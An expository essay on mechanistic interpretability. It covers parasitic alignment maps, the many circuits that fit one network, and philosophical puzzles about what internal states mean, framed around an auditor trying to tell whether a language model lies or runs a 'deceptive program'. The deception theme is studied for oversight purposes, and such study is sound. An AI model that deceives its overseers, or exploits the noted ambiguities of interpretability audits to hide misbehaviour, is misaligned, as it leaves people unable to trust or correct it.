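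In a second check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved prompts throughout the plane formed by the two coordinates that the flexible map uses, and recorded how the output changed. For both the gender and carry variables, the prompts separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The original prompts all lay in a middle region where the output stayed the same. When the researchers trained a map on the real connection between a subject's number and its verb, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms, and the direction that separated the prompts could match the direction that changed the output.

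However, perpendicular directions are only a warning sign. Parasites can also combine directions that are not perpendicular, and a model might process two directions separately even if they sometimes affect each other.

The third check removes the suspected feature. Llama got 99.1% of the sums right normally and 98.8% after the experimenters removed the two dimensions used by the carry map. Removing two random dimensions instead left accuracy at 99.12% on average. So the supposed carry variable can control the answer, but removing it barely affects the model's addition. The experimenters call this strong evidence rather than proof, because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one. The check can't help with the gender task, because the model never makes verbs agree with gender.

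Looking for unusual activations may not be enough either. In the three-unit network, the misleading swap activated a unit that was always 0 in normal use. But a parasite can steer through a direction the model uses all the time, so the altered activations may look like those from another ordinary prompt.

All of these checks leave open what it means for two directions to be causally unrelated. Sutter, Yao and colleagues think either of two conditions should usually be sufficient: the properties are unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are in English, or the directions don't interact inside the model. Applying the first condition requires knowing the subject matter, which an auditor may not. We know enough grammar to reject a link between gender and verb number, but we don't know in advance which of a model's internal properties should influence whether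 it lies.

A parasitic carry variable also doesn't show that Llama has no real one. The model might store the carry non-linearly, in which case the rotation missed it and the flexible linear map found a substitute. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore recommend using more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided researchers check whether the resulting pathways are parasitic.

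## How many different algorithms fit one network

An alignment can pass every check for parasites while competing alignments pass them too. This problem is called non-identifiability. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, their sum is identifiable but neither number is. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to explanations of networks. Under a given definition of a valid explanation, a network's explanation is identifiable if only one qualifies.

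They call two explanations incompatible if they serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The purpose has to be the same because explanations with different purposes can differ without conflicting, as when an electrician and a programmer describe the same laptop.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

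Nobody can list every explanation of a large network, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. An explanation is a claim about which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses and which units compute them.

Researchers look for such explanations in two directions. The first starts with a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible subset of the XOR network and found 85 perfect circuits. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for cut-offs that turn a unit's activations into 0s and 1s, and for logic gates that fit the result. They found 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536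 per circuit.

The second direction is to start with an algorithm and search for units that respond to interchange interventions as the algorithm's variables should. The search covered only two algorithms for XOR on this network. Both had mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, for a total of 159 different mappings.

### Two readings of the same units

A second XOR network of the same size shows where many of these interpretations come from. One of its circuits has 24. Call the two units in its second hidden layer P and Q. The cut-offs that Méloux and colleagues list for them imply this pattern:

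| Inputs | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | between 0.151 and 0.397 | between 0.777 and 0.987 |
| One 0 and one 1 | below 0.151 | above 0.987 |
| Both 1 | above 0.397 | below 0.777 |

If we threshold P at 0.151, P is 1 when the inputs are the same, and we can say the output unit negates P and ignores Q. If we instead threshold Q at 0.987, Q is 1 when the inputs differ, and we can say the output unit copies Q and ignores P. Both readings are correct for all four inputs.

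We could tell the two readings apart with a single swap, by running the network on two 0s and replacing P with the value it has when the inputs differ. The output would change to 1 under the first reading and stay at 0 under the second.

The search accepted both readings because it checks an interpretation only against combinations of activations that some input produces. Putnam's rock passed for a similar reason. This limited check also inflates the count, because the 24 interpretations use only six ways of labelling the activations with 0s and 1s, and those that share a labelling differ only in what a gate would do with a combination that never occurs.

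The search that starts from an algorithm does test swaps, so it should reject at least one of the two readings. But some pairs survive even that. In the same network, these two formulas for XOR both pass:

1. (A or B) and not (A and B)
2. not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

One unit stands for "A or B" in the first formula and for "not (A or B)" in the second. Another stands for "not (A and B)" in the first and for "A and B" in the second. Suppose both inputs are 0, and we copy the first unit's value from a run in which exactly one input is 0. In the first formula, "A or B" becomes 1 and "not (A and B)" is already 1, so the answer is 1. In the second, both parts inside the outer brackets are now 0, so the answer is also 1.

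The formulas also agree on every other swap, because each variable in one is the negation of the corresponding variable in the other. No experiment on these units could distinguish them, but the choice between them matters very little, and many people would call them one algorithm in two notations. Méloux and colleagues say they exclude trivial variations such as negated gates from their larger counts, but in this example they list the two separately among the four formulas that pass.

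### What changes the count

They repeated the searches on many networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layer size rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for searches starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

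Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as we might expect if computing more gates leaves less spare capacity. But the reduction stopped being significant after four gates. Training to a lower error had only a modest effect. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, yet the average number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had more than one explanation.

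Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that perform the name-completion task in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet each gets every example right. Further searches produced 20 good circuits, and one circuit with three connections. They could still find good circuits after removing any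 one of those three connections from the model.

A circuit that works alone may not work the same way inside the model. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit behaves differently when the rest of the model is running.

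Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, left the rest of the model running. He gave three small language models questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question he chose 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a question that asks only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 cases this made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) to the final one ("Scar").

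He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. He chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a new test. The results also show only where the model keeps the information that decides its answer, so the two subsets might be redundant parts of one algorithm.

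### Ambiguity inside a block

Some ambiguity about where a network represents something is provably harmless. For example, if a network represents the weekdays as a circle, two researchers may choose different axes for the plane containing it, but replacing both coordinates together has the same effect with either choice.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, turn this into a theorem. A block is a group of coordinates that together represent one concept. Some learning methods provably recover the blocks but leave the coordinates within each one undetermined. Zaghw and colleagues prove that after any one-to-one change within each block, every concept still has its own block, and setting the block still sets the concept. The same holds if we then reorder the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept.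 Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one algorithm that someone could have built on the same blocks.

Mixing two blocks shows what can go wrong. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 0 or 1 and each represent one concept. We switch to new coordinates:

Y₁ = XOR(X₁, X₂)

Y₂ = X₂

To set X₁ to 0, we now have to set Y₁ to the current value of Y₂ instead of a fixed value. The description still gives correct predictions, but we need both new coordinates to read off the first concept.

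The theorem assumes that both models are deterministic, that the researcher intervenes on whole blocks, and that she already has the right blocks and an algorithm that matches them exactly. A language model's activations on a fixed prompt are deterministic apart from rounding, and she can choose to intervene on whole blocks. The last condition is harder to meet, because finding the blocks is most of the work in interpretability and alignments with real models are approximate.

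Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea only on artificial data, using autoencoders with two blocks of two coordinates each. They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others, then dropped six of the ten because they reconstructed the data poorly. Edits to the reference autoencoder carried over to the remaining four with small errors. They left tests on real networks to future work. For now, an auditor can use the theorem to determine which differences between two alignments she can ignore, but not to find an alignment.

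### Whether two networks share an algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare two networks without choosing an explanation for either. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

To test two models, they make a variant of each by altering components that play no part in the task. The variant should still run the same algorithm as its original. If the second model runs that algorithm too, its activations should resemble the first model's about as closely as the variant's do. Sun and Toneva measure resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's, in both directions. Each round has two comparisons, one starting from each model. If the variant is the closer match s times in n rounds, then

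score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

For two models with the same algorithm, the variant should win about half of the comparisons, so s is close to n and the score is close to 1. If the variant always wins, s is 2n and the score is 0.

They first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four programs sorted the numbers and two counted them, and each program had 100 variants. Models with the same program scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name-completion task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier researchers had also found that the two families use different circuits.

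Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect resemblance with equivalence. If D is the distance between the two interpretations, then, with some terms combined,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e

Here r is the measured difference between the models' activations. Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. The last term, e, is the sum of several errors and is small only if the two models give similar outputs, if their activations and outputs predict each other well through linear maps, and if the activations reveal the relevant parts of the circuit. A second bound, in the opposite direction, shows that a large enough r rules out equivalence.

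With unrestricted mappings, nearly any network can implement a given interpretation, so κ is huge and the first bound is almost uninformative. Large models may also fail the linear condition, since an early layer may not yet contain the answer in any simple form. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that their measure may not suit activations that lie on complicated curved surfaces.

The method is also limited in practice because researchers must know which components don't matter before they can make the variants. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found. Even a high score shows only that two models work alike, so if two rival explanations fit the first model, both also fit the second.

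### Whether uniqueness matters

Some philosophers doubt that we should expect a single explanation. Williams and colleagues question the "One True Decomposition", the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts, whatever we want to explain. They point out that scientists often need several overlapping models for different aims, and that more than one level of description can be mechanistic. This is a good reason to accept different explanations for different purposes, but Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations even when they held the purpose fixed.

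People who want interpretability to provide understanding have more reason to insist on a unique explanation. If the output depends on P according to one explanation and on Q according to another, we don't yet understand the network. Preferring the simplest explanation won't always leave just one, and it didn't in experiments by Méloux and colleagues. They also doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a justification for anything it leaves out.

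The other response is that several valid explanations are harmless if they support the same predictions and the same control. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The two XOR formulas are also harmless, but the two readings of P and Q are not, because they predict different results for a swap.

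The evidence from language models is divided. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text, and varied how common the words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. They conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism.

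Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found the opposite on GPT-2 and the name-completion task. He asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of a model under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement of its size and the layers it mostly used. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

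Some of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at their layers, the figure fell to 27%. But the circuits' functional agreement was barely above chance, so they were not different descriptions of one mechanism. A third of them had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, which may be too few to do the task. That could explain part of the contrast with Makou and colleagues.

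Disagreements like Mahale's matter most to an auditor who wants to remove a behaviour. One analyst may tell her to edit the early layers while the other tells her to edit the late ones, and she would need to know which edit works.

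## What fixes the meaning once the causal structure is fixed

Suppose the auditor finds out which edit works, then learns exactly how each part of the model affects the others. She could still be wrong about what the parts mean, because more than one set of labels can fit the same causal description.

### One gate, two functions

The electronic gate from the discussion of mechanisms outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. The first three columns of this table give its complete behaviour. The last two show what it computes under each way of matching voltages to truth values (T for true, F for false).

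| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 V is true | If 0 V is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T → T | F, F → F |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, and the fifth is the truth table for OR. No measurement of the gate's voltages could show which labelling is right.

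Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* distinguishes this ambiguity from one that comes from how we group the physical states. Suppose a gate responds differently to low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if we count only high voltages as true, and OR if we count both middle and high voltages as true.

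Shagrir and Sprevak think we need to know what the voltages represent before we can say which function a gate computes. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst instead accepts that, without meanings, nothing makes the gate an AND gate rather than an OR gate. But we can still distinguish it from gates with a different pattern of voltages.

Connecting the gate to other devices seems to settle what its voltages mean. Suppose two smoke detectors each send the gate 5 volts when they detect smoke, and a sprinkler starts when the gate sends it 5 volts. The gate then starts the sprinkler only if both detectors find smoke. If the detectors instead send 0 volts for smoke and the sprinkler starts at 0 volts, the same gate starts the sprinkler when either detector finds smoke. But Frances Egan argues in her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that external facts like these concern causes, not meanings. To her, representational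 content is a "gloss" that neither explains what the device does nor determines what it computes.

### Newman's objection and Putnam's rearrangement

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of the problem in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we learn from science only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. On his view, we know that some relation with a certain pattern holds among its parts, but not which relation. Newman objected that we would then know almost nothing about that world, because such a relation exists in any collection with enough members.

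For example, suppose we know only that some relation holds from one thing to a second and from the second to a third. A spoon, a cloud and a newspaper fit this description, because we can define a relation that holds from the spoon to the cloud, from the cloud to the newspaper, and nowhere else. So we have learned only that there are at least three things.

Interpretability researchers can avoid the objection by specifying which relation they mean. If they claim that one part of a network causes changes in another, an experiment can prove them wrong. But the objection applies again if they don't specify what the parts represent. Every hidden unit's activity perfectly tracks at least one property of prompts, namely that of activating the unit. So saying that a unit represents some property is uninformative until someone names the property without referring to the unit's activity.

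Hilary Putnam later argued that even all the true sentences of a language don't determine what its words refer to. Suppose p is any rearrangement of the things in the world. We can reinterpret the language so that a name that referred to x now refers to p(x), and a predicate applies to p(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. If we treat relations in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

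Suppose p exchanges the cities of Paris and Rome and leaves everything else alone. "Paris" now refers to Rome, and "is the capital of" now holds between Rome and France, and between Paris and Italy. "Paris is the capital of France" is still true, because Rome stands in this new relation to France.

We might reply that "Paris" refers to Paris because Paris causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and we can reinterpret the word "cause" along with the rest. David Lewis objected in 1984 that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal. A causal theory of reference requires that causes link words to things, not merely that the sentence "causes link words to things" be true.

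Lewis himself preferred to rely on his distinction between natural and miscellaneous properties. If two interpretations make the same sentences true, the better one assigns the words properties and relations that are more natural. The new meaning of "is the capital of" makes special exceptions for two cities, so the ordinary one is better. But this doesn't help when the alternatives are equally natural, as true and false are for the gate.

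Left and right raise the same difficulty for a language model. In a perfect mirror image of our world, people would write exactly the same texts as we do. Their hearts would be on the side we call right, but they would call that side "left". A model trained on their texts would be identical to one trained on ours from the same starting weights. Yet the activations that stand for left in our model would seem to stand for right in theirs, because the two groups of writers had different surroundings.

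Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that matched numerical colour codes to colour names, then tested it on codes from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they changed which name went with which code but preserved the distances and directions between colours, and only 13% when they shuffled the names at random. Yetman uses the result to argue that language models do more than look up memorised answers. It also suggests that this model could use the structure of colour space with either the original or the structure-preserving labels, as long as some examples fixed which ones applied.

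### What could anchor the labels in a language model

One option is to start from inputs and outputs that already have meanings. Geiger and colleagues do this for the XNOR circuit, which checks whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They assume that the inputs stand for shapes and facial expressions and that the output stands for yes or no. The variable B₂ then gets its content, "those two faces have the same expression", from its place between the inputs and the output.

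If we swap the labels "smiling" and "frowning" for both faces, B₂ still records whether they match. However, what happens after B₂ doesn't determine which of its values means "same". If we read 1 as "different" and 0 as "same" for both B₁ and B₂, the last gate still gives the right answer, because it checks only whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. To rule out that reading, we need to know that B₂ is 1 when the faces match.

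A language model's inputs are tokens, which mean something to the people who write and read them. This is enough to fix the meaning of labels for properties of the text, such as being in French or having a plural subject. It doesn't show whether an activation we label "Paris" represents the city or only the word.

Another option is conceptual role semantics, which holds that a state's content depends on how it interacts with other states. The state for Paris would be the one that leads in the right ways to the states for France, the Seine and the Eiffel Tower. Harding reports in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that several researchers consider this a natural way to explain meaning in language models. But internal roles alone can't determine whether the states are about our world or its mirror image. One of those researchers, Pavlick, therefore adds a causal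 theory of reference. Others extend the role beyond the model to include the things the state is about.

Williams and colleagues mention related theories in which internal activity, like a map, represents whatever shares its structure. These theories also need fixed points, because a street map without names might fit more than one town.

Training history could also determine what a state means. In teleological theories, a state's meaning depends on the correlations that made it useful during evolution or learning. Suppose training preserves a state that is active in passages about cats because it helps the model predict words such as "purr". It isn't clear whether the state's function is to track cats or to track how people write about cats, since the two were correlated in training. Harding points out that the question is further complicated because developers train models with one objective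 and then tune them with others, and because models also learn tasks they weren't trained to do from examples in the prompt.

The last option is to fix meaning through direct relations to the world. Causal theories hold that a state represents whatever normally causes it, and informational theories hold that it represents what it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if mental representation consists in carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Text about cats correlates with facts about cats because many of the people who wrote it have seen cats.

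An activation that correlates with cats also correlates with the word "cat" and with the habits of people who write about cats. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and for a language model we must also ask what makes it represent cats rather than the word "cat". Harding cites a proposal by Mollo and Millière that the model's task must itself involve the world, and that current tuning methods encourage such tasks. For example, if trainers reward true answers, a state that tracks cats may be more useful than one that tracks common beliefs about them, but this depends on whether the trainers can tell true answers from commonly believed ones.

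Chalmers observes that information is a good guide to what perceptual states represent, but a weaker guide for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. How a state is used is a better guide for those concepts, but it leaves many cases undecided. Theorists increasingly combine information and use.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding doesn't try to decide between these theories. Instead, she proposes three criteria that many of them share, and describes how to test each one. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

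- **Information:** it carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She treats these as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. They are also relative to a task, so a pattern might represent a property in one task but not in another.

The variable B₂ meets the first criterion easily. If half the pairs of faces match, we start with one bit of uncertainty about whether the next pair will match. Once we know B₂, none is left:

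I(same; B₂) = H(same) − H(same | B₂) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

In a real network, Harding would train a probe and see whether it succeeds on new examples.

To test whether the system uses the information, she would intervene on the activations h with a function a that makes the property harder to read. Every successful probe g that could plausibly resemble the way the rest of the network reads h must become less certain:

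H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Probes for other properties should give almost the same predictions after the intervention as before. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention has removed only the information about number, we would expect both probabilities to move closer to 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" would suggest that the intervention had changed something else.

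Replacing B₂ with the result of a coin toss has a similar effect on the circuit. The circuit's answers are then right only half the time, so B₂ meets the second criterion. In contrast, the circuit that stored its final answer had a variable recording whether the first pair matched, but nothing used it. That variable meets the first criterion but not the second.

For the third criterion, Geiger and colleagues consider two smiling faces and set B₂ to 0, its value for faces that differ. This makes both B₂ and the circuit's answer wrong. Harding's own test starts from a mistake and tries to correct it. She imagines that the language model BERT judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing only the represented part of speech to "noun" should make BERT more likely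 to accept the sentence.

Changing one property and nothing else is hard. If every pair of faces with the same expression also showed the same person, B₂ might represent sameness of expression or sameness of person. A researcher could separate the two by adding pairs that match in only one respect. Harding accepts that, where properties are too closely correlated to control separately, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

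Existing methods also don't meet Harding's conditions. One of them, iterative null space projection, repeatedly removes the directions from which a linear probe can decode a property. Harding points out that this may also remove information about other properties, and that a non-linear probe may still recover the original one.

### How a state can be wrong

In the example with two smiling faces, we caused the error ourselves. It is harder to say when a network has made its own error. Suppose a network does the same task as the circuit, but enters its usual state for "same" when the first face is smiling and the second is frowning. We can describe that state in two ways.

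| First face | Second face | Network's state | "Same expression" | "Not a frown followed by a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frown | frown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| frown | smile | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| smile | frown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| smile | smile | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the state means "same expression", the network misrepresents a smile followed by a frown, which explains why it gets 4 of the 16 possible inputs wrong. A better description is that the state means "not a frown followed by a smile", in which case the state is always right and the network is correctly running a different algorithm.

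Geiger and colleagues recognise that this problem is general. Whatever mistakes a network makes, we can write an algorithm that makes the same ones, and it will fit at least as well as any other. If we always prefer the best fit, no internal state can be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a state is active for cats and sometimes for small dogs at dusk, we need some reason not to say that it means "cat, or small dog at dusk".

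Carrying information isn't enough to fix a state's meaning. In Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is the case only if it is the case. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that representing something can't require carrying information in this sense, because misrepresentation would then be impossible. Looser notions of information allow misrepresentation, but they still leave several ways to describe the same correlations.

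Error is therefore possible only if we sometimes have good reason to prefer a less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that one reason might be how the larger system responds to its mistakes. If it treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it, "same expression" describes what the network is moving towards. This seems plausible for a child learning the task. It is less helpful for a language model, because training to predict text moves the model towards what people wrote, including mistakes they often repeat, and the weights usually stay fixed after training.

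Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the less accurate algorithm may be simpler. If a network compares a million pairs of faces and gets five wrong, an algorithm that copies its errors needs a list of five exceptions. But simplicity doesn't help with our four pairs, because "not a frown followed by a smile" and "same expression" each need only one logic gate. Geiger and colleagues think that choosing simpler algorithms may generally lead to better predictions, which would give us a reason other than taste to prefer them.

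Harding's account offers another standard, under which a state is wrong if correcting it improves the output as measured by the task. This works well for a network trained for a single task, but with a general-purpose model, someone has to decide which task is relevant. An auditor could reasonably choose answering factual questions truthfully, but she should state that choice, because whether a state counts as wrong may depend on it.

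Yetman would drop the third criterion. He considers a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map, but someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. So the accuracy of a representation alone doesn't explain success or failure. He requires instead that a state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour.

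This is a good objection to treating every failure as a sign of misrepresentation, but it does little to show that something could represent without being able to misrepresent, since the faulty map of Toronto does misrepresent the side streets. Chalmers suggests a more modest role for the criterion, in which any adequate theory of representation has to allow for error, but the possibility of error doesn't help determine what a state represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out its own conditions for belief, calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes.

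An auditor needs labels for a model's internal states that allow the model to be wrong. Lying, as philosophers usually define it, requires saying something one doesn't believe. So if a model makes a false statement, she needs to know whether it internally represents the statement as true, and is mistaken, or as false, and may be lying. But if she always chose the label that fitted best, she might change the first state's label from "true" to "people often repeat this claim". That label could be correct every time, leaving her no way to describe the model as mistaken.

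### Concepts and propositions

B₂ can be wrong because its value amounts to a claim about two particular faces. The concept *Golden Gate Bridge* isn't true or false by itself. When a feature with that label is active on a passage about another bridge, we can call this an error only if we take the feature to mean something like "this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge". Philosophers call content that can be true or false a proposition. Williams and colleagues observe that talk of "features" hides the difference between concepts and propositions, and that researchers don't yet know whether or how models combine concepts into propositions.

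The same active concepts can belong to different propositions, as in "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that tries to recover which concepts go together in a prompt, such as one that says Greg lives in Italy and Alice lives in Japan. They train one probe to find names and another to find countries, then use a third to check which name and country the model has bound together. The third probe relies on evidence that bound items share their values in a particular subspace of the activations. They can then recover a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The method is limited to kinds of fact the researchers chose in advance.

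The auditor would still need to know whether the model treats the proposition as a belief or a goal, and interventions don't automatically settle this. If amplifying an activation makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the activation represents cats, but the activation could be part of a belief about cats or a plan to mention them.

Whether we label a state with a concept or a proposition also affects what we should expect when we edit it. Meng and colleagues located a middle layer that seemed important for a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. After they edited the model to put the tower in Rome, some related answers changed too. For example, it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. This looks like a change to a proposition, but Chalmers reports that the edit seems to work in only one direction. When later researchers gave an edited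 model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who had labelled the edited state "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would have expected it to.

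## Prediction of new behaviour as a test of a mapping

The label "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" failed on a prompt that nobody had used to make the edit. Perhaps a mapping is informative about a network only if it correctly predicts new cases. Putnam's labels for the rock yield no such predictions.

Researchers on both sides of a dispute about the theorem on alignment maps have proposed this test. The theorem implies that if the map can take any form, a network that solves a task runs every algorithm for that task that fits inside the network.

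### Vacuous or minimal

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous unless we restrict the map. A finding is informative only if it could have come out differently. Once an auditor knows that a model solves a task and is big enough, she can infer from their theorem that it runs a given algorithm, so she learns nothing more by examining the activations. Many researchers had reasoned that if an intervention changes the output as expected, the network must encode the feature in the way they proposed. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow unless we already know something about how networks encode information.

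Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep the permissive definition. In their view, we explain something causally when we can say what would change it. Any alignment lets us do that, because it gives the result of every intervention that the algorithm describes and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. They compare the theorem with older results, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. People often welcome such results because they let us infer something about the inside of an agent from its success. Similarly, we can read the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm that solves its task. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more we could demand if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one network at one time.

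This kind of control is real, but it doesn't depend much on the algorithm. We made the toy network follow the lying program by working out the program's answer ourselves and writing 0.7 or 0.1 into the second unit. Anyone who can write values into that unit can make the network print whatever they like without the program.

Geiger and colleagues can grant this, because they think a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. We almost never want to understand one fixed behaviour. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, we may want to know how it will behave after more training, and most tasks have no precise boundary. Sutter and colleagues also want maps that work beyond their training data. They call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, because building it requires perfect information about the activations and the rest of the network.

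So the two groups disagree less about the evidence than about what "implements" means. The definition still matters to people who read an auditor's report, because under the permissive one, "this model implements a deceptive program" could be true of an honest model.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate their standard with a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. Suppose she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she uses the XNOR circuit in its general form, she should succeed with shapes and arrows too. If she fails, the variable B₂ represented sameness only within a limited domain, if at all.

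### New sentences and new names

The simplest test uses new examples of the same kind, as interchange intervention accuracy already does. The contrived maps often pass it. In the equality tasks, the objects were random lists of numbers, so practically every object in the test was new. Yet an algorithm that the network had not been trained to run scored highly under non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the maps generalise so well.

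The training and test sets in the name-completion task shared names but no sentences, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-410M with different names in the two sets.

| Model | Map | Some names shared | No names shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Non-linear | Perfect alignment | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | Non-linear | Perfect alignment | Perfect alignment |
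| Fully trained | Linear | Nearly perfect | Reasonably high |

Sutter and colleagues say in their main discussion that the map fails to generalise to new names, but they don't specify the model. Their appendix shows that the non-linear map failed only on the untrained model.

This is probably because an untrained model has no general procedure for printing names. To make it print "Juana", the map has to produce activations that the random weights happen to turn into "Juana", and those activations don't help with "Kristi". A trained model probably handles most names in the same way, so a map trained on some of them also works for the rest.

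Changing the names therefore distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, which changing the sentences had not done. But the experiment tested only one algorithm on one model. The non-linear map might have worked just as well on the trained model with a different algorithm, so the result doesn't show which algorithm the model runs.

### Two inputs that always agree

A very small network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, shows what kind of new input we need. A hidden unit copies X₁, and the output copies the hidden unit, so X₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose we only run the network on (0,0) and (1,1).

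A researcher proposes an algorithm with three variables, in which Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂. She correctly matches Y₂ to the hidden unit and Y₃ to the output, but matches Y₁ to X₂ instead of X₁.

| Inputs (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Output she predicts | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | set hidden unit to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | set hidden unit to 0 | 0 | 0 |
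| (0,1) | none | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | none | 0 | 1 |

Her mapping identifies the wrong input as the cause, but it still passes every test on the first two inputs, including the interventions on the hidden unit. It fails once the inputs differ.

She could defend the mapping by adding the condition that X₁ and X₂ are equal. Her predictions would then be correct, but X₂ still wouldn't be a cause of the output, because disconnecting it wouldn't change the output on (0,0) or (0,1). The mapping was already wrong before the failed prediction on (0,1) revealed the mistake.

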